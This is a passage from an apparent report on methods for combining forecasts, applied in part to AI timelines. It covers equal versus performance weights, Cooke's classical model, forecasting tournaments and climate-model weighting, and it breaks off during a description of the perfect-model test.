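In theory the best weights can never do worse than equal ones, but in practice simple averages repeatedly match or beat estimated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the field with a bibliography of more than 200 items, noted that the simple average had performed "best or almost best" in many studies. One of the larger tests was a competition in the early 1980s that ran many forecasting methods on 1,001 economic time series. The organisers also combined the methods in two ways. Both combinations did well against the individual methods, and the simple average did better than the other.

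The name "forecast combination puzzle" comes from Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country, and made a separate forecast of economic growth from each predictor. These forecasts were unstable and on average did worse than a benchmark that used only past growth, but combinations of them often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to reconcile with the standard theory, in which recent performance should be useful.

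The evidence for equal weights is mixed. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tested five procedures for estimating weights, and two beat the unweighted average. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tried a range of schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. When researchers try many schemes on the same data, some will beat the average by luck, so a scheme chosen for its results needs to be tested on new data.

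Equal weights don't usually win by much either. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, reanalysed an earlier study by Stock and Watson and concluded that the simple average's advantage there was too small to matter in practice. Newer methods also come close to a tie with equal weights. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to combine two standard families of time-series model, and the network's combination beats their plain average in about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

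### Explanations of the puzzle

Smith and Wallis attribute the puzzle to the estimation error described above, and support this with simulations and the reanalysis. If the true best weights are close to equal, estimating them can only add noise.

Another explanation is that the best weights change. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes how shifts in the process that generates the data can make estimated weights unreliable. Suppose A and B swap error variances after the analyst fixes the weights, so A now has the larger errors. The weight of 0.68 on A then gives a variance of 1.03, but the plain average still gives 0.91. A longer history reduces estimation error but makes this problem worse, because more of the data come from before the change.

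*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that noise in the weights is not the main cause. It argues that this noise has, to a first approximation, no effect on the usual statistical test for comparing two combinations. Fitting the underlying models to data also adds noise, which can hide even large differences due to the weights. If that is right, a tie between two sets of weights is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the test may fail to detect a difference.

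Elliott and Liao offer the most recent of these explanations, which starts from a gap in the estimation-error account. Regression usually works well, so noise in the weights can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. To test this, they took US GDP forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters that ran from 1968 to 2019. They formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had forecast at least 40 of the same quarters. On the data used to fit them, the estimated weights always beat the average, as they must. On other data, the average did better in about half of the groups.

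The forecasters in that survey had errors of similar size that were strongly and positively correlated. Elliott and Liao therefore generated random sets of forecasters with equal error variances and positive correlations. For the great majority of these sets, the best possible weights improved on equal weights by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past outcomes, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the expected loss of accuracy from estimating the weights. With 200 outcomes, about 90% of the gains were still smaller than that loss.

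The result also depends on the assumption that none of the best weights is negative. In one simulation with seven forecasters and 100 outcomes, the average squared error was 1.43 for the plain average and 1.50 for estimated weights. When Elliott and Liao dropped the assumption, estimated weights did better, with an error of 1.40 compared with 1.47 for the plain average. So the case for equal weights is strongest when the sources are similarly accurate and none is useful mainly for cancelling another's errors.

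This applies only partly to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. There are no past arrivals from which to estimate weights, which favours equal weights by default. But published timelines differ in method far more than GDP forecasts do, so the right weights could improve accuracy much more. If B's typical error were three times A's, with the same correlation of 0.5, the plain average would have an error variance of 3.25, compared with 1.00 for A alone.

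*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* gives an example of this risk. It finds that equal weighting is good on average but has no limit on how badly it can do in the worst case. Weights based on the inverse of recent error cut the worst-case loss from 9.7% to 2.8%, although they stayed nearly equal except where one forecast was clearly better. That protection requires recent errors to measure. For AI timelines, an analyst could apply the rule only to shorter-range forecasts, and would have to argue that accuracy on those carries over. (Researchers who weight experts by their answers to test questions have a long-running dispute of their own over equal weights.)

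### Medians and trimmed means

A plain average gives every source the same weight, so one wild forecast can move it a long way. Many analysts use the median instead, as the organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risks did for their headline results. Others use a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The probabilities of transformative AI by 2050 in Epoch AI's review show how much the choice can matter:

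| Probability by 2050 | Mean | Trimmed mean (highest and lowest dropped) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Five judgement-based forecasts | 53% | 55% | 60% |

The median of the five models' forecasts is 11%, little more than half the mean. It is the forecast of the semi-informative priors, and it would stay the same if biological anchors gave 90% instead of 47%. That would be an advantage if the 47% were a typing error, but if it reflected evidence that the other four models lack, using the median would discard that evidence.

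Medians also avoid a problem with averages, which a few very late forecasts can push centuries into the future. The median of the five models' dates is "after 2100", and would still be if the latest date became "never".

But the median can be unstable when forecasters fall into two camps. Suppose five people put the probability of an event at 5% and four put it at 80%. The median is 5%. If one person moves from the larger camp to the smaller one, the median jumps to 80%, while the mean rises only from 38% to 47%. The median also does not reflect the smaller camp's view, which might matter a great deal to someone preparing for the event.

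Medians of probabilities can also fail to sum to 100%. Suppose three sources divide their probability between arrival by 2030, arrival in the 2030s, and arrival later or never. Each gives 60% to a different period and 20% to each of the other two. The median for every period is then 20%, for a total of 60%. An analyst can rescale the medians to sum to 100%, but the results are then no longer medians.

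Trimming is a compromise, and it has two kinds that are easy to confuse. Elliott and Liao mention the standard advice to drop forecasters who have done poorly, which requires a track record. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts doesn't require one, but it gives a source zero weight because of its answer rather than its quality. A forecaster who alone noticed something important will often have an extreme forecast, and so will one who misread the question.

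### Who chooses the list

The most serious objection to equal weights is that they are not neutral. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), a study of stock return forecasts, describes equal weighting as a "model-agnostic approach" that treats all predictors symmetrically. That is true once the predictors are chosen, but choosing them is itself a way of setting weights.

Epoch AI's ten timelines can produce quite different results at equal weights. The five models give 20% by 2050, and all ten sources together give 37%. If Epoch AI had listed the six anchors in Cotra's model as separate models, and they had averaged 47%, they would have made up six of the ten entries in the model-based group and raised its result to 33%, with every entry still weighted equally.

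Equal weighting also depends on what counts as one source, which isn't always clear. The AI Impacts survey has 738 respondents, Samotsvety's forecast comes from eight people, and Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts come from one person each. Weighting the four sources equally gives 51% by 2050. Weighting each person equally gives 40%, because the survey then has nearly 99% of the weight. Climate scientists face the same question when they give each model one vote, since some groups submit several models.

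An average of forecasts can count the same information many times, even when the forecasters are distinct. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later*, analyses forecasters who each combine public information with something only they know. Suppose there are eight of them, and that the public information and each private piece are equally accurate and independent, with an error variance of 1. Each forecaster has two equally good pieces of information, so each gives half the weight to the public one. The average therefore also gives it half the weight, although it is only one of nine equally good pieces. The average has an error variance of 0.28, whereas giving each of the nine pieces a ninth of the weight would reduce it to 0.11.

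Changing the weights on the eight forecasters can't fix this, because all their forecasts contain the public information in the same proportion. The analyst has to subtract some of it. In this example, the efficient forecast is 1.78 times the average minus 0.78 times a forecast based on public information alone. Wallis reports a study of economic growth forecasts for 38 countries in which a related correction reduced the typical error by about 5%. For AI timelines, the public information might be a widely read report such as Cotra's, but few forecasters publish what they would have predicted without it.

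Defenders of equal weights can reasonably reply that every method of combination starts from a list, so the choice of list is not a special weakness of theirs. An analyst can also write down the rules for inclusion before looking at the forecasts, such as one forecast per team, the latest version only, and a stated definition of AI. Where several sources belong to one family, the analyst can average within the family first. Splitting Epoch AI's five models into inside-view and outside-view families, with equal weight for each family, gives 23% instead of 20%. A duplicate also matters less as the list grows. It raises a source's share of the weight from 20% to 33% on a list of five, but only from 2% to 4% on a list of fifty.

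Elliott and Liao add that when a set contains many nearly identical forecasts, an analyst can ignore the copies and average the rest. They also tested a rule for doing this, which averages every subset of three or more forecasts and keeps the average with the smallest past error. In a simulation with seven forecasts, three of them near-copies, the average squared error was 1.30 for this rule, 1.33 for estimated weights and 1.38 for the plain average. When the correlations were randomly generated, however, the plain average did better, with an error of 1.43 against 1.46 for the subset rule. In both simulations, the rule used 100 past outcomes to choose the subset.

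Without such a history, someone has to decide which AI timelines are copies. This is easy when two forecasts use the same model with small changes, but much harder when two teams that have read the same papers publish similar dates, because they may agree due to the shared reading or due to separate evidence. With equal weights, the analyst makes fewer decisions than with judged weights, and most are yes-or-no decisions that other people can check. But one doubtful inclusion in a list of five can still change the result more than a modest change in the weights would.

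## Weights earned on questions with known answers

An analyst can test the sources instead of judging their weights or weighting them equally. Each source answers questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn, and a stated formula turns the scores into performance weights. This can work even when nobody can observe the target for decades, because the weights come from other questions. It assumes that sources who do well on the test questions will also do better on the target.

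### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the best-known version of this idea in the late 1980s and called it the classical model. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the formulas.

The analyst starts with a set of calibration questions, usually about ten, from the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers, but should know enough to make a sensible estimate. One panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in the United States in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

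For each question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first value, a 50% chance below the second, and a 95% chance below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about those proportions.

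The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well they do. If there are N questions and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers in the four intervals, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum, and T is zero if the shares match perfectly. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square table with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means the expert's probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

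An expert could do well on that score by giving enormous ranges every time. The second score, information, rewards narrow ones. The analyst takes the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel gave for a question (and the true answer, if known), and usually adds 10% of that span at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this range that an expert's four intervals cover, the information score for the question is

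0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

An expert's unadjusted weight is their statistical accuracy times their average information score. The analyst then sets a cut-off for statistical accuracy and gives zero weight to any expert below it. The analyst rescales the remaining weights to sum to one and uses them in a linear pool of the experts' full distributions.

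### An example with three experts

Suppose experts A, B and C answer ten calibration questions and one question of interest. The table shows their answers to the question of interest, which has a range of 0 to 120. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that each expert's average information score on the calibration questions equals their information score on the question of interest.

| | A | B | C |
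|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Values for the question of interest | 10, 40, 70 | 35, 50, 65 | 100, 105, 110 |
| Information | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.98 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |

C has five times A's information score, but a statistical accuracy about sixty times lower, so C gets almost no weight. B is less accurate than A but gives narrower ranges, so B's weight is nearly as high. Cooke intends this pattern. Statistical accuracy varies by orders of magnitude between experts, so it dominates the product, and information mainly separates experts who are about equally accurate.

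The weights make a big difference to the answer. Suppose the decision depends on whether the quantity exceeds 80. If each expert's probability is spread evenly within each interval, A and B both put the chance at about 4%, and C puts it at 96%. Equal weights give 35%, performance weights without a cut-off give 8%, and dropping C gives 4%. If C has noticed something that the others missed, the classical model's answer will reflect little or none of it, because C's confidence was wrong on half of the calibration questions.

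But with only ten questions, the gap between A and B could easily be luck. B's statistical accuracy of 0.31 means that an expert with perfectly accurate probabilities would do at least this badly about 31% of the time. If one more true answer had landed above B's top value instead of in the interval below it, B's statistical accuracy would have been 0.10 and B's weight would have fallen from 0.48 to 0.23.

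The analyst sets the cut-off from the calibration questions, not by opinion, usually by trying each possible level, scoring the resulting combination on those questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the level with the highest product. Cooke includes a cut-off so that, over a long series of questions, experts get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Without one, they could sometimes raise their expected score by misstating them. For the same reason, he rejects the simpler approach of searching for whatever weights give the best combined score, since on real data those weights often don't reflect how well each expert did.

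### How the weights perform in real studies

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Their topics included invasive carp in Lake Erie, melting ice sheets and errors by air traffic controllers. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions.

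The first test compared performance weights with equal weights on the same calibration questions that had produced the performance weights. Performance weights had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times information) in 32 of the 33 studies, and their score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights. In the exception, a study of child health insurance in Nebraska, performance weighting put all the weight on one of the four experts, who scored 0.05, while equal weights scored 0.26.

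That result is weak evidence, because a method whose weights and cut-off were chosen using certain answers should do well on those answers. A true out-of-sample test would need the answers to the questions of interest, which analysts rarely get. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. They split each study's calibration questions, set the weights using about 80% of them, and scored both combinations on the rest. They averaged the results over every such split. For a study with ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight used to set the weights.

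Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur about one time in a thousand. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, and in the worst study, on surgical procedures, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights.

The gain also came entirely from narrower distributions. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted combination's information score was about twice that of equal weights, but its statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. That is an improvement for someone who wants a sharper estimate, but someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises may prefer equal weights. Colson and Cooke regard the loss of accuracy as small, because individual experts' accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands. But the factor of 1.4 depends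 on multiplying the two scores, and a rule that gave accuracy more importance could reverse the result in some studies.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights out of sample in 42 of the studies. The mean statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. An expert whose probabilities were exactly right would average 0.5, so neither combination was badly overconfident.

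They also checked whether the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true answers. The plain average of the experts' medians had errors typically 65% larger than those of the performance-weighted median. The median of an equally weighted pool of full distributions had errors only about 13% larger, so for point estimates, asking experts for full distributions helped more than weighting the experts. On the ground beef question, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while both pools had medians close to the true answer of 200.

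### Whether the experts really differ

Critics of performance weights doubt that a short test can identify the better experts. Bolger and Rowe (2015), for example, argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. An expert might do badly on the test because of tiredness, distraction or an unlucky choice of questions, and none of these would carry over to the target questions.

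Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were only noise. For each question, they randomly dealt the experts' answers out among imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They did this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would exceed 95% of the scrambled averages in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

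This is good evidence that experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and that these differences persist across questions within a session. It doesn't show that the weights from any one study are right. The researchers estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, they recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Only 8 experts ever received any weight, and for 7 of them the weight ranged from zero to one depending on which three questions were left out. The researchers concluded that cross-validation supports the method, "but not a specific PW combination", meaning a particular set of performance weights.

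### What the critics found

Robert Clemen, whose 1989 review is part of the case for equal weights, was the first to ask how the classical model does out of sample. In 2008 he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to larger sets of studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, then no significant difference in 40. The table puts Clemen's result beside two other tests that Colson and Cooke review and the two cross-validations described above:

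| Test of performance weights against equal weights | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|
| Clemen, leaving out one question at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, splitting long question sets in half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of questions set the weights | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, same design with more studies | 42 of 49 studies |

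Cooke objects that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weights, and the pool gives heads 50%. Now remove one tail. The first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives heads 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. The pool gives only 32% to the actual result of whichever toss is left out, so it looks much worse than it is.

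The example has some force, but it relies on the tosses coming out exactly even. If the score adds up over questions, then leaving one toss out gives a fair estimate, averaged over all the ways ten tosses can fall, of how weights based on nine tosses would do on a tenth. Weights that change so much on a single toss are unreliable. Another problem with the tests, which Colson and Cooke found, is that different researchers' programs gave different results for the same studies. This may explain some of the disagreement in this literature. Cooke invented the method and is an author of both later tests, although the data are public and anyone can repeat the tests.

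*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) tested the classical model on eight groups, with 58 participants in total, who had answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 and 0.60 with two versions of performance weights that used a cut-off. Statistical accuracy was about the same, so again the gain came from narrower distributions. In some groups, the best estimates from these two versions were less accurate than the median individual's.

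Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and conclude that performance weights are not guaranteed to help. They scored the weights on the same 13 questions used to set them, so even the modest gain may overstate the benefit. They think calibration questions are useful mainly because they provide evidence for whichever combination the analyst uses, including the equally weighted one. The evidence supports this claim better than it supports Cooke's stronger one.

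### Forecasting tournaments

Classical model studies usually have about ten calibration questions per panel, while forecasting tournaments have hundreds. In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament in which teams of researchers collected forecasts of political, economic and military events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, weighted its forecasters by their track records.

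*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes the rule and uses 694,442 of the project's forecasts on 303 questions. Each forecaster had one score for accuracy on questions that had already resolved and another for how often they updated their forecasts. Both ran from 0.1 to 1, so on each score the worst forecaster counted a tenth as much as the best. The rule left out the accuracy score for anyone with no resolved questions. A final step adjusted the combined probability to improve its calibration.

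According to *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, prediction market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the forecasts in both of the seasons it covers. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. The weights used only results available when each forecast was made, so this was close to a real out-of-sample test. The researchers made all three changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the performance weights contributed.

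The project also selected about 2% of its participants as superforecasters based on their record. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero.

Another team in the tournament tested the classical model directly. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues put the previous year's best participants into a separate group without telling them. This group did better than the others in every year it existed, though the difference was not statistically significant in the year they report in detail. Applying Cooke's weights within the group that year improved its accuracy slightly, but not significantly. The members had all qualified by doing well, so they may have differed too little for weighting to help much.

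*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) helps to explain why the gains are small even though skill is real. It compared tournament forecasters' accuracy in one season with their accuracy in the next. A forecaster's past accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with their average accuracy the next season, which means it accounts for about half of the variation in those averages. Its correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast was only 0.12 to 0.14, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between individual forecasts. Weights based on a good record should therefore improve accuracy over hundreds of questions, but they can't do much for any particular one. The paper also found that the median generally beat the mean, which suggests that limiting the influence of extreme forecasts helped too.

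### Metaculus and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Metaculus used to calculate two combined forecasts for the same questions. Its Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction weighted forecasters by past performance and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, to correct for excessive caution.

The size of the Metaculus Prediction's advantage over the median is disputed. According to one published figure, it was 24% ahead on yes-or-no questions between 2015 and 2021, and 9% ahead on questions about quantities. A critic who divided up the track record in several ways could not find a gap near 24%, and thought the two forecasts were about equally good in practice. On questions about quantities, they were roughly level by one standard score, and the median was ahead by another. Even a clear advantage would have been hard to attribute to the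 weights, because the Metaculus Prediction also differed from the median in other ways.

Epidemic forecasting provides a cleaner comparison, because many teams forecast the same quantities every week and learn the results within weeks. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared ways of combining the models submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. A trained ensemble weights the models by their recent scores, and an untrained one weights them equally. They concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice for public health officials, because the models' relative accuracy kept changing and some forecasts occasionally went badly wrong. Trained ensembles could help, mainly where some teams consistently did well.

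The Hub had far more scored forecasts than any classical model study, and its test questions were almost identical to its targets. So even a lot of relevant data isn't enough to set good weights if the best source changes from month to month.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging several forecasts from a language model matters a lot, but that minor variations on the average do not meaningfully improve it. Larger gains came from recalibrating the result and from a "supervisor" model that investigated disagreements between forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests whether combinations of weaker language models can beat the strongest one, but it uses scores on the test questions to decide which models are weaker. The comparison can therefore show that a good combination exists, but not that anyone would have picked it beforehand.

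### When performance weights work

The successful cases share three conditions. One is that there are enough scored questions to tell the sources apart, which takes more questions when the sources are similar. The Good Judgment Project had hundreds of questions to separate forecasters of broadly similar skill. Classical model studies need only about ten because their experts differ enormously. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. A test that short can identify a wildly overconfident expert, but it can't rank two good ones. The method's out-of-sample success was most closely related to how accurate the best expert was, and had almost no correlation with the number of experts or calibration questions.

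The scored questions also need to resemble the questions of interest. In tournaments this happens almost automatically, since next season's questions are much like this season's. In classical model studies, the analyst has to make the questions similar. Cross-validation can't test whether they are similar enough, because it uses one part of the calibration set to predict another. Success in cross-validation in 42 of 49 studies shows that skill carries over between calibration questions, but not whether it carries over to longer-range or harder questions of interest.

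Finally, the differences in skill have to last. They lasted from season to season for tournament forecasters and from question to question for Cooke's experts, but often didn't for COVID-19 models.

### What stays a matter of judgement

Cooke's weights are rule-based, because anyone can recalculate them once the answers are in. Cross-validation tests them on a small scale. But people have to make several choices before applying the formula.

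The most important choice is which calibration questions to ask. Hemming and colleagues found little detailed guidance on what makes a good one, and say that deciding what is relevant is subjective when a field has no clear boundaries. They also had trouble finding questions that would resolve within three to six months, even about a reef that scientists monitor closely. Analysts can ask about existing data instead, but experts may look up the answers. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best set of questions often takes longer than writing them. The choice matters because it can determine which forecasters get the most weight. Questions about chip prices might favour a different group of AI forecasters than questions about the spread of new technologies.

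Someone must also decide what counts as a good answer. Suppose an expert's middle value is exactly right on nine questions out of ten, and the tenth answer falls below the expert's lowest value. The classical model gives this expert a statistical accuracy of about 0.003, though most people would consider the performance brilliant. The accuracy is low because the model counts an answer equal to the middle value as falling in the interval below it, which puts nine of the ten answers in one interval. The score is meant to find people whose whole distributions are reliable. That purpose is defensible, but an analyst who wanted accurate point estimates would need a different score.

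The remaining choices are more technical:

- The analyst decides how far to extend the range beyond the experts' values, and whether to measure information on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale.
- The information score can be an average over all the questions or specific to each one. The second version lets experts reduce their own weight on a question by giving a wider range.
- The lowest weight can be zero, as in the classical model, or a tenth of the highest, as in the Good Judgment Project's accuracy score.
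- Small conventions can matter too. When Hemming and colleagues changed how they treated true answers of zero on two questions, the statistical accuracy of many of their groups improved.

An analyst can make all of these choices before seeing any expert's answer to the question of interest. In classical model studies, the experts or the decision-makers usually agree in advance to use whichever combination scores best on the calibration questions, even if that is equal weights. This makes it hard to steer the weights towards a preferred answer, which is the main danger with judged weights. Someone who knows which experts expect early dates can still favour those experts by choosing questions they are likely to get right, so the question writers should not know the experts' forecasts.

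## Weighting climate models by performance and independence

Scientists cannot yet check a climate model's temperature projection for 2090, but every climate model also simulates the recent past, which they can compare with observations. They have used such comparisons to set performance weights for forecasts that will not resolve for decades, which makes climate projection the closest worked precedent for weighting AI timelines. In both fields, the outcomes are far in the future, the sources disagree, and many of the sources are related to one another. The climate modellers in Sebok and colleagues' study set weights by opinion and settled on equal ones, while other climate scientists compute unequal weights with a published formula.

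### One model, one vote

A climate model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice on a computer. Research centres around the world run their models on the same experiments and share the results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose fifth and sixth rounds are called CMIP5 and CMIP6. Climate scientists have traditionally averaged the results with equal weight for every model and used the spread between models to measure uncertainty. They call this approach model democracy. Earlier assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US National Climate Assessment relied on it, according to *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments* (Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti, 2017).

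Model democracy depends on four assumptions: the models are equally credible, they are independent, their errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth, and their range covers the plausible outcomes. There are good reasons to doubt all four. When Sanderson and colleagues compared the CMIP5 models with the observed climate of North America, even a cautious formula gave the best model more than six times the skill weight of the worst. Modelling centres share ideas, code and whole components, so their models are not independent, and related models tend to share errors that averaging can't cancel. The CMIP6 models as a group also tend to warm too fast. Nobody designed CMIP to cover every plausible future. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) describes contributors ranging from long-running programmes to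 new groups with a version of someone else's model.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, conclude that it is time to abandon strict model democracy, the practice of treating all models equally. They point to the large differences in performance, the overlap between models and the growing number of models, and argue that equal treatment is "meaningless" for some questions. Sanderson and colleagues add that scientists should have a tested weighting formula ready, because if many centres copied a poor model, it could badly bias the plain average in a future round of CMIP.

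Knutti and colleagues also record two common arguments against weighting. The first is that measuring a model's performance is not the same as measuring its quality. It's easy to calculate how far a model's rainfall is from observed rainfall, but scientists do not agree on how to turn that difference into a measure of how good the model's projection will be, and then into a weight. Weather forecasters can check their skill repeatedly, but confidence in a climate projection has to come from understanding how the climate works and whether the model includes the relevant processes, which is partly subjective. The second argument is that relying on one or a few models is risky because the result may be biased or overconfident.

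### The ClimWIP formula

The method that grew out of this work is called ClimWIP, short for Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, give the weight of model i, before rescaling so that all the weights sum to one, as

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

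Dᵢ is the model's distance from the observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The numerator is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly and falls towards zero as the match worsens. The denominator is roughly the number of times the model appears in the ensemble. It is 1 for the model itself, plus nearly 1 for every close copy and almost nothing for every unrelated model.

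Suppose models A, B and C match the observations equally well, but A and B are identical and C is unrelated to them. The numerator is the same for all three, while the denominator is 2 for A and B and 1 for C. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives A and B 1/4 each and C 1/2, so A and B together count as much as C.

C's weight falls if it is farther from the observations. With σ_D at 0.5, A and B still at a distance of 0.5, and C at 0.75, the numerator is exp(−1), or 0.37, for each twin and exp(−2.25), or 0.11, for C. Halving the twins' numerators gives 0.18 each, and the final weights are 39%, 39% and 22%. C now has less weight than either twin because its independence no longer makes up for its poorer fit.

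The constant σ_D controls how sharply the formula reduces a model's weight for a poor fit. The next table shows its effect on three unrelated models at distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 from the observations.

| σ_D | Model at 0.5 | Model at 0.6 | Model at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 0.43 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

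The ranking of the models never changes, but their weights range from nearly equal to concentrated on one model. At 0.43, the value Brunner and colleagues used, the best of these three models has eight times the weight of the worst, although its distance from the observations is only about 40% smaller.

The other constant, σ_S, sets how close two models must be to count as related. The adjustment for independence has no effect if σ_S is so small that even near-copies count as unrelated, or so large that all the models count as copies of one another. Brunner and colleagues calibrated σ_S on repeated runs of the same model, which differ only in their starting conditions and should therefore count as copies.

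### How scientists measure the distances

To calculate D, Brunner and colleagues compared each model with observation-based maps for 1980 to 2014. They used five features:

- the geographical pattern of temperature
- the year-to-year variability of temperature
- the temperature trend
- the geographical pattern of air pressure at sea level
- the year-to-year variability of that pressure

The maps show differences from the global average, so a model does not lose weight for being slightly too warm everywhere. That error is uncorrelated with how much warming a model projects. A model is less likely to match five features by luck than one.

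They calculated S from maps of average temperature and pressure, including the global average. Early versions of ClimWIP used the same features for both distances, which drew the objection that as models improve, they should all come to resemble the real climate and therefore one another, and the formula would then lower their weights for being accurate. Merrifield and colleagues describe the solution of using separate features for performance and independence. Average temperature and pressure help identify a model's origin.

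Brunner and colleagues tested the fingerprint by adding copies of models already in the ensemble. When they duplicated MIROC6, which has no close relatives, its weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. When they duplicated MPI-ESM1-2-HR, which has several relatives, its weight fell by only about 20%, and its relatives and one model with no obvious connection to it also lost weight. The method therefore detects most family relationships, but it can also classify models as related only because their output is similar.

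### The perfect-model test

No formula can determine the right value of σ_D from the observed past alone, because the aim is to predict the future. Climate scientists therefore practise on futures they already have. In a perfect-model test, they let one model stand in for the real world:

1. They remove one model from the ensemble and treat its simulated past as if it were the observations.
2. They weight the remaining models by how well they match that past.
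3. They use the weighted models to predict the removed model's future.
4. They compare the prediction with the future that the removed model simulated.
5. They repeat the process with each of the other models as the truth.

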